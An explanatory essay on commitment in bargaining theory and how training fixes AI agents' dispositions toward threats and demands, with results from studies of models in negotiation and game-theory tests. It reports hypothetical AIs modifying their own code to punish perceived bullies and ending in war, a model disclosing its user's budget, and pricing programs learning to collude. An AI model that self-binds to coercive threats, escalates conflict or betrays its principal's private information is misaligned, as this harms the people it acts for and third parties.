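# Trained dispositions as commitments fixed before an AI agent acts

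## Bargaining, commitment and the race to commit first

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a restriction one side places on its own later choices so that the other side will adapt. In a commitment race, each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has bound itself to. The classic account of commitment dates from the 1950s and concerns strikes, house sales and nuclear deterrence. Writers on AI safety began studying commitment races much later, partly because they worried that software agents could bind themselves more easily and firmly than people can.

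An AI agent here means an AI model that acts for someone, for instance by negotiating a price. Before it starts bargaining, such an agent already has dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in a certain way to a kind of situation, such as refusing threats or insisting on a share. Its developer, the company that trained it, did much to shape them. If those dispositions already determine how the agent will bargain, it is not obvious who is making the commitment.

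### The power to bind oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) counted most conflicts as bargaining, because in most conflicts what one side can get depends on what the other side decides to do. The bargaining may be explicit, as when one side offers a concession, or tacit, as when one side occupies strategic territory. This definition requires neither words nor a contract, so two programs that adjust to each other's behaviour are also bargaining.

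The theory of commitment comes from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), published a few years earlier. The paper looked at the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Both would prefer any price in between to no deal, so at each of those prices at least one of them would still give ground if he had to, and the other knows it. These limits don't determine a price. In the end, one of them concedes because he thinks the other will not.

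A bargainer can do better by making himself unable to concede. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window, in full view, wins because he can no longer swerve, which leaves the other driver to swerve or crash. In Schelling's version, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes how Cortez burned the ships that had brought his small force to Mexico, so that his soldiers could not reason their way into a retreat.

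Game theorists had mostly overlooked all this. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that much of the field in the 1950s used models that included only what each group of players could jointly guarantee itself, leaving out the order of moves and what each player knew. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who rebuilt the theory in the following decades, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make a firm commitment.

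### The 60–40 game

A small game shows the incentive precisely. Two sides, A and B, divide 100, and each either insists on 60 or yields. The first number in each cell is A's share and the second is B's.

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A insists** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to yield, A does better by insisting (60 against 50). If A expects B to insist, A does better by yielding (40 against 0). The same holds for B. The even split is therefore unstable, since either side could gain 10 by insisting while the other yields. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has three such equilibria. In two of them, one side insists and the other yields. In the third, each side insists at random with a probability of one in five.

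If A commits to insisting and B learns of this before making any commitment of its own, B can only choose between 40 and nothing, so it takes 40. If B had committed first, A would have taken 40 instead. The side that commits first gets 20 more than the other, and it doesn't have to be stronger, cleverer or richer. But B has to know about A's commitment, because otherwise B may also commit to insisting, and then both get 0.

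Schelling's paper contains nearly the same game, except that both sides get nothing if both yield, which he reads as "no sale". The difference matters a little because in the 60–40 game both sides do decently if both yield, yet each has a reason not to.

Shared expectations can also settle such a game without commitment. Myerson describes a similar game in which two people near a valuable object each either claim it or defer. If everyone expects the first person to claim it, the second does best to defer, and Myerson interprets that shared expectation as a simple model of ownership. A custom that the seller insists and the buyer yields would settle the 60–40 game in the same way. But this works only between parties who share the custom, and AI agents from different companies may not.

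### What a commitment needs in order to work

Schelling's examples depend on the commitment being fixed, lasting, and known to the other side. One example that meets all three conditions is a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000.

The bet fixes his response by changing what he will want to do when the moment comes. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, for a house worth $20,000 to him, so he needs no willpower to refuse. Vagueness would undermine this, because the other side will expect the maker of a commitment to use any room for judgement to get out of it. Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little discretion as possible. He also noticed that an opponent can attack a commitment by arguing that it does not cover the case at hand.

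The seller could try to undo the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and adding that otherwise he will sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. If the third party accepts, the whole range of prices is open again. Schelling's remedy was for the buyer to bet with so many people that gathering them all would cost too much. A commitment has to hold against everyone who would profit from undoing it, and after a failed threat that can include the person who made the commitment.

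Finally, the seller has to know about the commitment and find it credible, meaning that he has good reason to believe the buyer will carry it out. Otherwise the buyer gains nothing by giving up his flexibility. The seller also has to learn of the commitment in time. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. When two people there bargain face to face, the first to make a firm offer wins. When they bargain by post, the oath binds on signature, so both can be bound to incompatible prices before either receives the other's letter. In the 60–40 game, this is the outcome in which both sides get zero. Schelling added that difficulty in communicating can favour a side that cannot receive messages, provided that the other side knows this, because a letter cannot deter it from committing.

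A bargainer can also commit by sending someone else to negotiate. Schelling described agents whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, and whose opponents can see this. A buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months is in a strong position. The bargainer can also send an agent whose aims differ from his own, which is now called strategic delegation. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the motorist it insures because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

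### Kokotajlo's commitment races

People find commitments hard to make. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to bind themselves, and most of his essay is about the makeshift methods they use instead. In *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), Kokotajlo (2019) asked what happens when that difficulty goes away, since an advanced AI might bind itself by altering its own code.

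His argument concerns agents that choose their actions entirely by expected consequences, which he calls consequentialists. In his narrow sense of the term, such agents do not care how their present options came about, even if someone arranged those options to pressure them. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever the expected consequences of doing so are better than those of resisting.

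Reputation ordinarily limits this. Even a pure consequentialist will not hand over its lunch money if doing so brings the bully back every day. Kokotajlo argues that this restraint can fail when the stakes are high enough or the reputational effects weak enough. Citing the folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, he adds that the first mover's advantage can survive even when the parties meet repeatedly.

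The consequentialist that commits first can largely steer those that commit later, so each wants to commit early. Each also has a reason to wait, because an agent that has thought longer about its situation will choose better commitments. As a group they would do best to learn more before committing, but any agent that waits risks learning of another's commitment and having to submit to it. They therefore commit sooner than is wise, possibly before they understand what they are committing to.

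For Kokotajlo, who commits "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the others, not on clock time. Each agent learns along its own timeline, and at any point on it the agent submits to the commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose that on Monday A binds itself to insist, and on Tuesday B does the same without having heard about A. A gains nothing by having bound itself earlier, and both get 0. Now suppose instead that on Monday B studies A's code and works out that A will bind itself on Wednesday. B is already the follower, even though A has not yet acted. On this account, learning about a rival can be a handicap, which is an odd result for agents that are supposed to be rational.

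In Kokotajlo's example of how this goes wrong, two AIs each foresee the danger, think briefly about game theory, and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they disagree about what counts as bullying. For one, it is any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

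The two standards agree in symmetrical cases, such as an even division of 100, but can differ in asymmetrical ones. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and one of them can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each AI 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the limited AI about 33 and the other about 67, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If the limited AI follows Nash and the other follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, each asks for a share that is fair by its own standard and considers the other's demand unfair.

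One objection is that clever agents would see such an outcome coming. Kokotajlo answers that the race pushes them to commit before they have become clever in the relevant ways. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He replies that they do happen, especially where no authority keeps order, and that AIs may have more devastating commitments available and less to fear from retaliation. A third objection is that an agent gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many other tricks that it could not hurt anyone. He says only that he hopes so and would not count on it.

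He labelled the claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and was not certain that the problem is a big one. The post has no formal model or experiment. It establishes that if agents care only about consequences and can bind themselves at will, they face pressure to commit early. Whether real AI agents will fit that description depends on how people build them.

### Updatelessness

An agent can also make all of its commitments at once by choosing a policy, which specifies what it will do in every situation it may meet. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, even when that information makes another act look better.

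Suppose that A's best plan in the 60–40 game, judged beforehand, was to insist no matter what. A then learns that B has irrevocably committed to insisting. An ordinary agent would update on the news and take 40, but an updateless A still insists and gets 0. Insisting looks foolish at that point, but the plan is attractive because a rival that foresaw it would have had no reason to commit against A. Kokotajlo treats going updateless as making many commitments at once, and he thinks consequentialist agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. This raises the earlier difficulty again, because no real agent can think everything through, so each must decide how long to think before it fixes its plan. He says he once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.

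### Where a trained model fits

Kokotajlo's agents race because they choose their commitments during the interaction and adjust to what they learn. A deployed AI model might do neither, because its developer trains it before it meets a given counterpart, and training may leave it with a response that stays the same whatever it learns at run time about its rival's commitments. Such an agent has no commitment left to choose and so no reason to race, unless it can still pick its own bargaining procedure. It resembles Schelling's buyer, whose board chose a fixed limit for him.

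Training has already settled how a deployed model will bargain, so its developer chooses the commitment. This conclusion is reconstructed from the work of Schelling and Kokotajlo, though neither draws it. The conditions for a working commitment then become factual questions about trained models: how firmly training fixes a response, whether the response survives what happens to the model afterwards, and whether a rival can find out about it.

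If the claim holds, it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the race moves to the developers. Each company would like to be the first that others see releasing a model that insists on 60, so that the others train theirs to yield, and companies that fear coming second will decide how their models bargain before they have thought it through. On the second reading, the race ends, because committing first helps only against a side that will adapt, and models with settled responses do not adapt. Ending the race would not be enough to produce good bargains, since two models that insist on 60 whatever they learn get 0 every time they meet.

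## How training sets an agent's bargaining responses

Developers train a language model in stages, and any stage can shape how the model bargains. Sometimes the developer chooses the bargaining response, but often it is a by-product of training for something else, and nobody notices it until someone tests for it. Developers therefore don't choose all of their models' commitments, since an accidental disposition can bind an agent as firmly as a deliberate one.

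### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. That text contains many examples of haggling, ransom demands and strikes. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that it also includes economics textbooks. They cite experiments in which language models behave much like the textbook agent who maximizes expected utility, sometimes with human biases, but they also cite work that disputes whether models have stable preferences. Developers choose the text, though hardly with threats in mind, so any bargaining response that pretraining produces is a by-product.

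The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples that pair prompts with good answers until it produces similar answers. If the examples show an agent turning down an ultimatum, the developer has chosen that response. But fine-tuning also changes behaviour that the examples don't cover. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that researchers fine-tuned to put security flaws into code. The model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which it had not done before the fine-tuning. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes an agent on customer-service transcripts in which staff placate angry callers might end up with an agent that gives in to threats.

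In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may predict how human evaluators would rate the answer, but a reply that evaluators find helpful and candid can hurt the user when the model negotiates for them. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that when a seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price, a candid answer helps the seller. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget while negotiating a rental, which OpenAI probably did not want.

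The score can also come from results, such as profit. The developer then chooses the goal, and the agent learns its responses through practice. Hadfield and Koh review simulations in which separate pricing programs learned by competing with each other repeatedly and ended up holding prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

Finally, a developer can train the model on a written specification of its character. In constitutional AI, for example, the developer supplies a set of principles and trains the model to choose the outputs it predicts will fit them best. This gives the developer the most direct control, because the developer can state the desired response outright, as in "do not pay extortion". Principles that don't mention bargaining can still have side effects on it. One that favours accommodation and avoiding conflict, for instance, determines much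 of how the model bargains.

Huang and colleagues found that training unrelated to bargaining can change how a model negotiates. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on grade-school maths problems. Its maths improved, but it became worse at protecting its user's private information in negotiations and at resisting manipulation. Fine-tuning the model to write stories also changed its negotiating scores. It gave away less but made less progress on the user's task, which suggests that it was simply saying less that was useful.

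### Why this resembles a commitment

Before an agent enters any particular bargain, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise its average score over many practice situations. After release, the weights normally stay fixed while the agent negotiates. If a supplier threatens the agent, its answer depends on what scored well months earlier in situations that only roughly resembled this one.

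Philosophers and economists had already asked whether people benefit from having such dispositions. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) deals with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Gauthier's constrained maximiser does not cheat people who share his disposition, even when he would gain by it. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire this disposition, because it brings the highest utility one can in practice get from dealing with such people, and that once one has it, it is rational to act on it.

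Gauthier argued, as Parfit (2001) recounts, that being trustworthy is a better bet than looking trustworthy and cheating, because people are translucent, meaning that their real intentions sometimes show. Parfit held that a disposition can be worth having even when it is irrational to act on it. Whether acting on the disposition is rational matters less for a trained model than for a person, because a developer can install the disposition without first convincing anyone that it is rational to act on it.

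The economist Robert Frank treats emotions as a way for people to commit themselves in advance. A blush may embarrass a liar by giving away the lie, but people find it easier to trust someone they know to be a blusher. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987), tastes develop according to how well they help people commit to acts that will later look unattractive. An emotion then works like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer. Frank later made the same argument about anger, saying that people hesitate to rob a man who would spend more than his loss to get even.

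Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed an evolutionary version of this idea in the early 1990s. In it, people act on their preferences, but material success determines which preferences become common. A preference for punishing unfair offers reduces a person's material payoff each time they act on it, but it can spread if others can see it and make fairer offers as a result.

*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) applies this method to a game in which a player may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she predicted that the player would leave the open one. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more, but the type of player who takes both finds the closed box empty. Albert and Heiner find that when predictors can observe a player's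 type, evolution favours players who take their own predictability into account, and these players take only the closed box.

In each of these accounts, other people react to the disposition, and their reactions count toward how well it does. Evolution acts on the difference between the honest person's whole record and the cheat's, including the deals that nobody offered the cheat. Training usually compares only two answers to the same message.

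### A threat game

A simple game shows the effect of this difference. A threatener decides whether to threaten a target, and the target either gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener always carries out the threat.

| | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 0 | 0 |
| **Threat, target gives in** | −4 | 4 |
| **Threat, target refuses** | −10 | −1 |

Suppose a developer trains a model against opponents who always threaten it. The model loses 10 if it refuses and 4 if it gives in, so training makes it increasingly likely to give in. Giving in is the right response to these opponents, since nothing the model does will stop them from making threats.

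Suppose that opponents know how the target behaves and threaten only when they expect to gain from it. If the target refuses with probability r, the threatener's average gain is 4(1−r) − r = 4 − 5r, which is negative when r is above 0.8. A target that refuses more than four times in five therefore receives no threats and loses nothing, which is the best result it can get.

A learner that starts with a low refusal rate r will have trouble discovering that refusing often enough ends the threats. While r is below 0.8, the threats continue and the target's average payoff is −4(1−r) − 10r, or −4 − 6r. It loses 4 if it never refuses, 7 if it refuses half the time, and almost 8.8 just before the threats stop. A learner that refuses 30% of the time and tries 35% sees its average loss grow from 5.8 to 6.1, so it returns to 30%. Small steps lead it down to never refusing, even though a large increase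 in r would have ended the threats.

When r is above 0.8, the agent receives no threats, so training provides no evidence about how to answer them and does not reinforce refusal. Later training for another purpose could weaken the refusal, much as the maths training changed how Qwen3-4B negotiated. Nothing would correct this drift while r remained above 0.8. Once r fell below 0.8, the threats would return and training would push it lower.

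### Where the opponent's reaction drops out

The same thing is visible in the mathematics of a standard training method, the policy gradient. Write V(θ) for the average total reward of a policy whose adjustable numbers are θ, and ∇ for the direction in which a small change to θ raises a quantity fastest. The policy takes action a in situation s with probability π(a | s), and R is the total reward from one episode, meaning one complete run of practice. The textbook formula is

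∇V(θ) = E[ R × Σ ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode and E is the average over many episodes. In practice, the developer's software runs some episodes, works out for each action what change to θ would make it more likely, and makes that change in proportion to the reward. Practical versions replace R with a measure of how much better than usual the result was.

The formula comes from writing out the probability of an episode. That probability is a product of the agent's choices, π(a | s), and the world's responses, P(s′ | s, a), where s′ is the next situation. The opponent is part of the world, so its behaviour belongs in P. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and its gradient would ordinarily contain a term for each factor. But the textbook derivation assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions. P then does not depend on θ, its gradient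 is zero, and the term disappears. An opponent that knows the policy and adjusts to it makes P depend on θ after all, and the full formula becomes

∇V(θ) = E[ R × Σ ( ∇ log π(a | s) + ∇ log P(s′ | s, a) ) ]

with one more term if the rewards themselves shift with the policy. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive a theorem of this kind, in which one extra term covers the effect of the policy on the world's responses and another its effect on rewards.

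In the threat game, let p(r) be the probability that opponents threaten. The target's average payoff is p(r) × (−4 − 6r), and its slope has two parts:

−6p(r) + p′(r) × (−4 − 6r)

where p′(r) is the rate at which threats become more common as r rises. The textbook formula includes only −6p(r), which always points towards giving in. The other part is the deterrent effect, and it is positive wherever more refusal means fewer threats.

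Restoring the missing part does not always help. If opponents switch abruptly at r = 0.8, p′(r) is zero everywhere else, so a learner taking small steps still gets no gradient signal from the switch. Suppose instead that they react gradually, with p(r) = 1/(1 + e^(5r−4)), so that they threaten 98% of the time if the target never refuses, half the time at r = 0.8, and 27% of the time if it always refuses. At r = 0.8 the two parts are −3 and +11, so the full formula raises r where the textbook version lowers it. But below about r = 0.49 the total is negative, so a learner that starts at 0.2 still slides down to never refusing, where it loses 3.9 on average, although it would lose only 2.7 by always refusing. The value of r left by pretraining and fine-tuning can therefore determine the outcome.

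### What Bell and colleagues proved

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general result about learners in Newcomblike decision processes, which it defines as those where the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes.

Bell and colleagues open with an example close to the threat game. Suppose a driverless car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. Careful driving will probably look better, because it prevents accidents and adds only a little time to the journey. But once a whole fleet is known to drive carefully, people start cutting in front of the cars, and journeys take much longer. Bell and colleagues cite real reports of drivers bullying cautious autonomous cars. The experiment gave the wrong answer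 because it compared the two ways of driving when other drivers didn't know the car's policy and so couldn't react to it.

The theorems cover value-based learners, which estimate how good each action is in each situation and take the highest-rated action more and more often. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable in every situation that keeps coming up, meaning that each action the agent takes there is the best available, given that it has that policy.

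In one version of Newcomb's problem, a player who always takes one box earns 10 and a player who always takes both earns 5. But whatever the player's policy, taking both boxes on a given play earns 5 more than taking one. Taking both is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and a learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on always taking one box, even though that would earn it twice as much.

The same result holds in the threat game. Once a threat has arrived, the target loses 4 by giving in and 10 by refusing, whatever its general policy. By the theorem, a value-based learner can settle on refusing only if the threats stop altogether, or if it stops trying the alternative and so never learns that giving in loses less.

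Some learners never settle. Bell and colleagues prove this for particular environments, and in their simulations of a rock-paper-scissors game with heavy penalties for losing, the learners kept cycling between moves. The researchers left policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, to future work. Their theorems therefore do not apply directly to such models, but the slope calculation for the threat game leads to the same problem.

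Developers also retrain their models after release, which may give opponents time to react. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) showed that when a policy changes its own environment, repeated retraining reaches a stable policy under certain assumptions. A stable policy is one that is optimal in the environment it creates. But it need not be the best policy, because each round of retraining treats the environment as fixed and doesn't account for how the next policy will change it, as Chen and Huang (2025) explain in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*.

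A model that always gives in to threats is stable under retraining. Opponents threaten it constantly, and in its records giving in led to smaller losses than refusing, so a developer who retrains it on those records gets the same model back.

Basu and colleagues tested how much this can reduce returns in a simulated eight-by-eight grid, where one agent proposes moves and a second agent, responding to the first one's policy, may override them. After 1,000 rounds, their method, which includes the missing terms, had reached an average return of about 18, while two retraining methods had reached about 5 and about 0. The gap came from the omission described above, though a grid this small is very different from a language model.

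### What it takes to train a model to refuse

Comparing whole policies avoids the trap. A developer could train several versions of a model, test each against opponents who have had time to learn how it behaves, and keep the version with the best overall result. In the threat game with opponents who threaten only when it pays, the version that always refuses scores 0 and the version that always gives in scores −4. Selection works this way in Güth and Yaari's approach, and Bell and colleagues note earlier results in which learners that assign values to policies rather than actions converge on the best policy they consider. The process is slow because opponents must learn how each version behaves before the developer can compare them.

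Opponents can also adapt during training. Suppose one episode consists of several meetings with the same opponent, who stops making threats after the first refusal. A model that always gives in loses 4 per meeting, while a model that refuses at the first meeting loses 10 in total. Over three meetings, giving in loses 12 and refusing loses 10, so refusing is already better. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover this because the opponent reacts to the refusal within the same episode. However, the model may learn to refuse only when it expects further meetings. An opponent who adapts between episodes does not help in the same way, because no single episode contains both the refusal and its benefit.

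If neither condition holds, training a model on the target's real losses teaches it to give in, provided that it encounters threats and tries both giving in and refusing. A developer who wants a model that refuses has to use another method, such as supplying examples or a written principle, or changing the scores, for instance by scoring giving in at −12 instead of −4. Changing the scores works like Schelling's bet, because it makes giving in worse for the model than fighting.

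When people or other models score an agent's responses to threats, the scores depend largely on how those evaluators reason about threats. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that maximize a score from an overseer and found that two decision theories guide them, the agent's own and the one the overseer uses to calculate an action's expected utility. Evaluators will score a refusal lower if they look at the losses it caused, but may score it higher if they consider how a model that refuses threats would fare in general.

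The claim that developers choose their models' commitments is more likely to hold when a model refuses threats than when it gives in to them. A model that reliably refuses threats probably does so because someone wanted it to, but a model can learn to give in without anyone having thought about it.

### Loyal Agents: training against a fixed counterpart

*Loyal Agents*, in which Huang and colleagues measured the by-products of maths and story training, is mainly about training negotiators deliberately. It covers what an agent discloses and whom it believes, but not threats like those in the game above. The researchers wanted agents that carry out the user's task without revealing anything the other side could exploit, such as a budget or a deadline.

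In the disclosure training, the agent replies to a message from a counterpart, played by another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The counterpart cannot see the user's private record and tries to reconstruct private facts from the reply. A third model then judges how much the counterpart recovered and how far the reply advanced the user's task. The reward is the progress minus half the leakage, both measured from 0 to 1, so a reply that makes full progress but reveals half of the private information scores 0.75. The agent produces several replies to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Huang and colleagues call this adversarial training, although the counterpart is not trained.

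The experiment compared three small open models trained in this way with their untrained versions, which were tested both with and without a prompt asking them to reason about loyalty first.

| | Leakage, untrained | Leakage, prompt only | Leakage, trained | Task progress, untrained and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 58% | 54% | 19% | 52%, 60% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 37% | 19% | 6% | 58%, 63% |
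| **Marin-8B** | 57% | 57% | 13% | 51%, 62% |

Training cut leakage sharply in every case, and the models also made more progress on their tasks, so they had not just stopped talking. The prompt reduced Llama's leakage considerably but hardly changed that of the other two models. The remaining leaks often came from over-explaining, where an agent made a legitimate request and then added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. The researchers also checked whether the models had learned to lie instead, and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of replies, about as often after training as before. Because an AI model assigned the scores, the researchers compared its leakage ratings with those of human annotators on 60 cases and found a correlation of 0.775.

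The new behaviour carried over to a counterpart the models had not encountered before. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-4B kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage and Llama kept 82.5%. When the researchers removed the counterpart's attempts at reconstruction and instead scored replies directly against a list of secrets, the resulting model leaked 22.6 percentage points more.

Researchers trained a model to keep a buyer's budget secret before any negotiation began, and found that it largely continued to do so against a different opponent. Training against a fixed counterpart was enough because secrecy helps the buyer immediately, even if the seller doesn't know that the agent keeps secrets. Refusing a threat, by contrast, only leaves the target worse off unless opponents learn of the habit and adapt.

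Discretion may work differently once counterparts adapt. A seller who has dealt with many such agents might learn to treat silence about a deadline as a sign that there is one. The counterpart in *Loyal Agents* had no chance to learn this, so the training did not push the models to prevent it.

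## Bargaining dispositions measured in current models

If training settles how a model bargains, different models may behave differently in the same game, but each model should behave the same way when the wording, the opponent or the instructions change. In experiments published in 2026, models differed greatly from one another, but a single model's choices could also shift a great deal with its opponent and its prompt, the text that describes its situation and task.

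### The same games for 25 models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games. Each of the 51,906 trials was one game, usually lasting ten rounds. The models received the rules, payoffs, number of rounds and history of play as text, and chose between options labelled with neutral letters such as J and F. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies.

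Ten of the games measured cooperation, and four of those were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played only once. The models differed much less in auctions and in games where both players gain by matching each other's choices.

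Affonso concludes that the developer's identity predicts cooperation better than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Affonso supports this with an average and a range for each developer but doesn't formally compare the predictors. When calculated from the 25 models' averages, the developer's share of the variance is about 40%, so most of the variance is between models from the same company. Cooperation ranges from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Among those two companies' models alone, the developer accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

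The pattern therefore comes mostly from Anthropic, whose four frontier models all fall between 69.0% and 71.5%. But those models came from two neighbouring versions, 4.5 and 4.6, while OpenAI's and Google's spanned several generations. Some of Anthropic's consistency may only reflect how close together it trained its models.

### Reactions to the opponent

Results also vary a lot within one model. Opus 4.6's cooperation has a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points across its trials, compared with about 20 points across the averages of the 25 models. Much of the variation within a model occurs because most models react to what the other player just did.

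| | Cooperation after opponent cooperated | Cooperation after opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its opponent does, so it comes closest of these models to having a fixed response. Opus 4.6 plays something like tit-for-tat. Training may have fixed that rule just as firmly, but Opus's move in a given round depends on its opponent. Llama 3.3 cooperates more with players who have just defected, so an opponent that noticed this would gain by defecting.

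These reactions make average cooperation rates harder to compare. Opus 4.6 cooperated about 32 percentage points more than Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, but its opponents were also more cooperative. Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in only 50%, partly because Haiku had to play models that nearly always defect. Haiku's reaction rates imply that it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the opening round, instead of 37%, if it had faced Opus's mix of opponents. That would remove nearly half of the gap, although opponents' cooperation depends partly on how the model treats them.

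### Demands, offers and Chicken

The bargaining test closest to the 60–40 game was the Nash demand game, in which two players simultaneously demand a share of 100. Each gets what it demanded if the total is 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41. Two players who each demand 41 leave 18 unclaimed, and an opponent who knew that a model would demand 40 could safely demand 60.

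When the sixteen cheaper models bargained with one another, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, though these averages could hide occasional large demands. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, close to the human average of 40%. OpenAI's newest models offered less in the ultimatum game and demanded more in the first game.

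Affonso argues that cooperativeness and bargaining toughness are separate traits, because a model that cooperates 70% of the time demands no less than other models. The range of 32% to 51% cannot establish this, because every model that cooperated about 70% of the time was a frontier model, and the frontier models never played against other models. The two traits may well be unrelated within the cheaper group. If so, a developer could make a model friendlier without making it a softer bargainer.

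Most of the models were cautious in Chicken. Of the 25 models, 20 scored below 0.09 on the study's index of risk-taking, which is based on how often a model drives straight. If a model insisted only 9% of the time in the 60–40 game, a rival that always insisted would average about 55, while one that always yielded would average about 49. Many of these models would therefore be good targets for a rival willing to commit to insisting.

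### The last round

A commitment has to hold when carrying it out no longer benefits whoever made it. The final round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma is a rough test of this, because nobody can retaliate afterwards and the models know which round is last. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in that round.

In the tenth round, when the threat of retaliation was gone, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 56% to 59% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 47% to 1.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61% to 32%, even though its overall average was within three points of the other frontier Claude models.

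Affonso interprets the Claude results as cooperation for its own sake, perhaps a product of constitutional AI, but says the models may just not be reasoning backwards from the end of the game. The commitment would then be weaker, because a prompt that pointed out the incentive not to cooperate might undo it.

### Changes between versions

The study also followed cooperation through successive releases. The table compares models of the same line.

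| Line | Average cooperation, older to newer |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Mini** | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| **OpenAI, Nano** | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| **OpenAI, full-size** | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| **Google, Flash** | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% |
| **Google, Pro** | Gemini 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% |
| **Anthropic, Opus** | Claude 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% |

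Affonso summarizes OpenAI's record as a fall from 50.3% to 1.5% and Google's as a rise from 8.3% to 56.8%. The OpenAI figures compare a Mini model with a smaller Nano model, so they mix the effects of size and generation. The Mini line alone also fell steeply, but in the full-size line GPT-5.4 recovered most of the earlier loss. Google's rise also reversed in its Pro line.

The paper overstates the effect of upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. It warns that a business doing so would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but in the paper's own averages defection rose from about 50% to 94%, slightly less than double.

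The jump from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 is among the clearest signs of instability. Both models played the same fixed strategies, and their 95% confidence intervals (17% to 29% and 40% to 57%) do not overlap. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended the change, and a commitment that depends on such a trait may last only until the next release.

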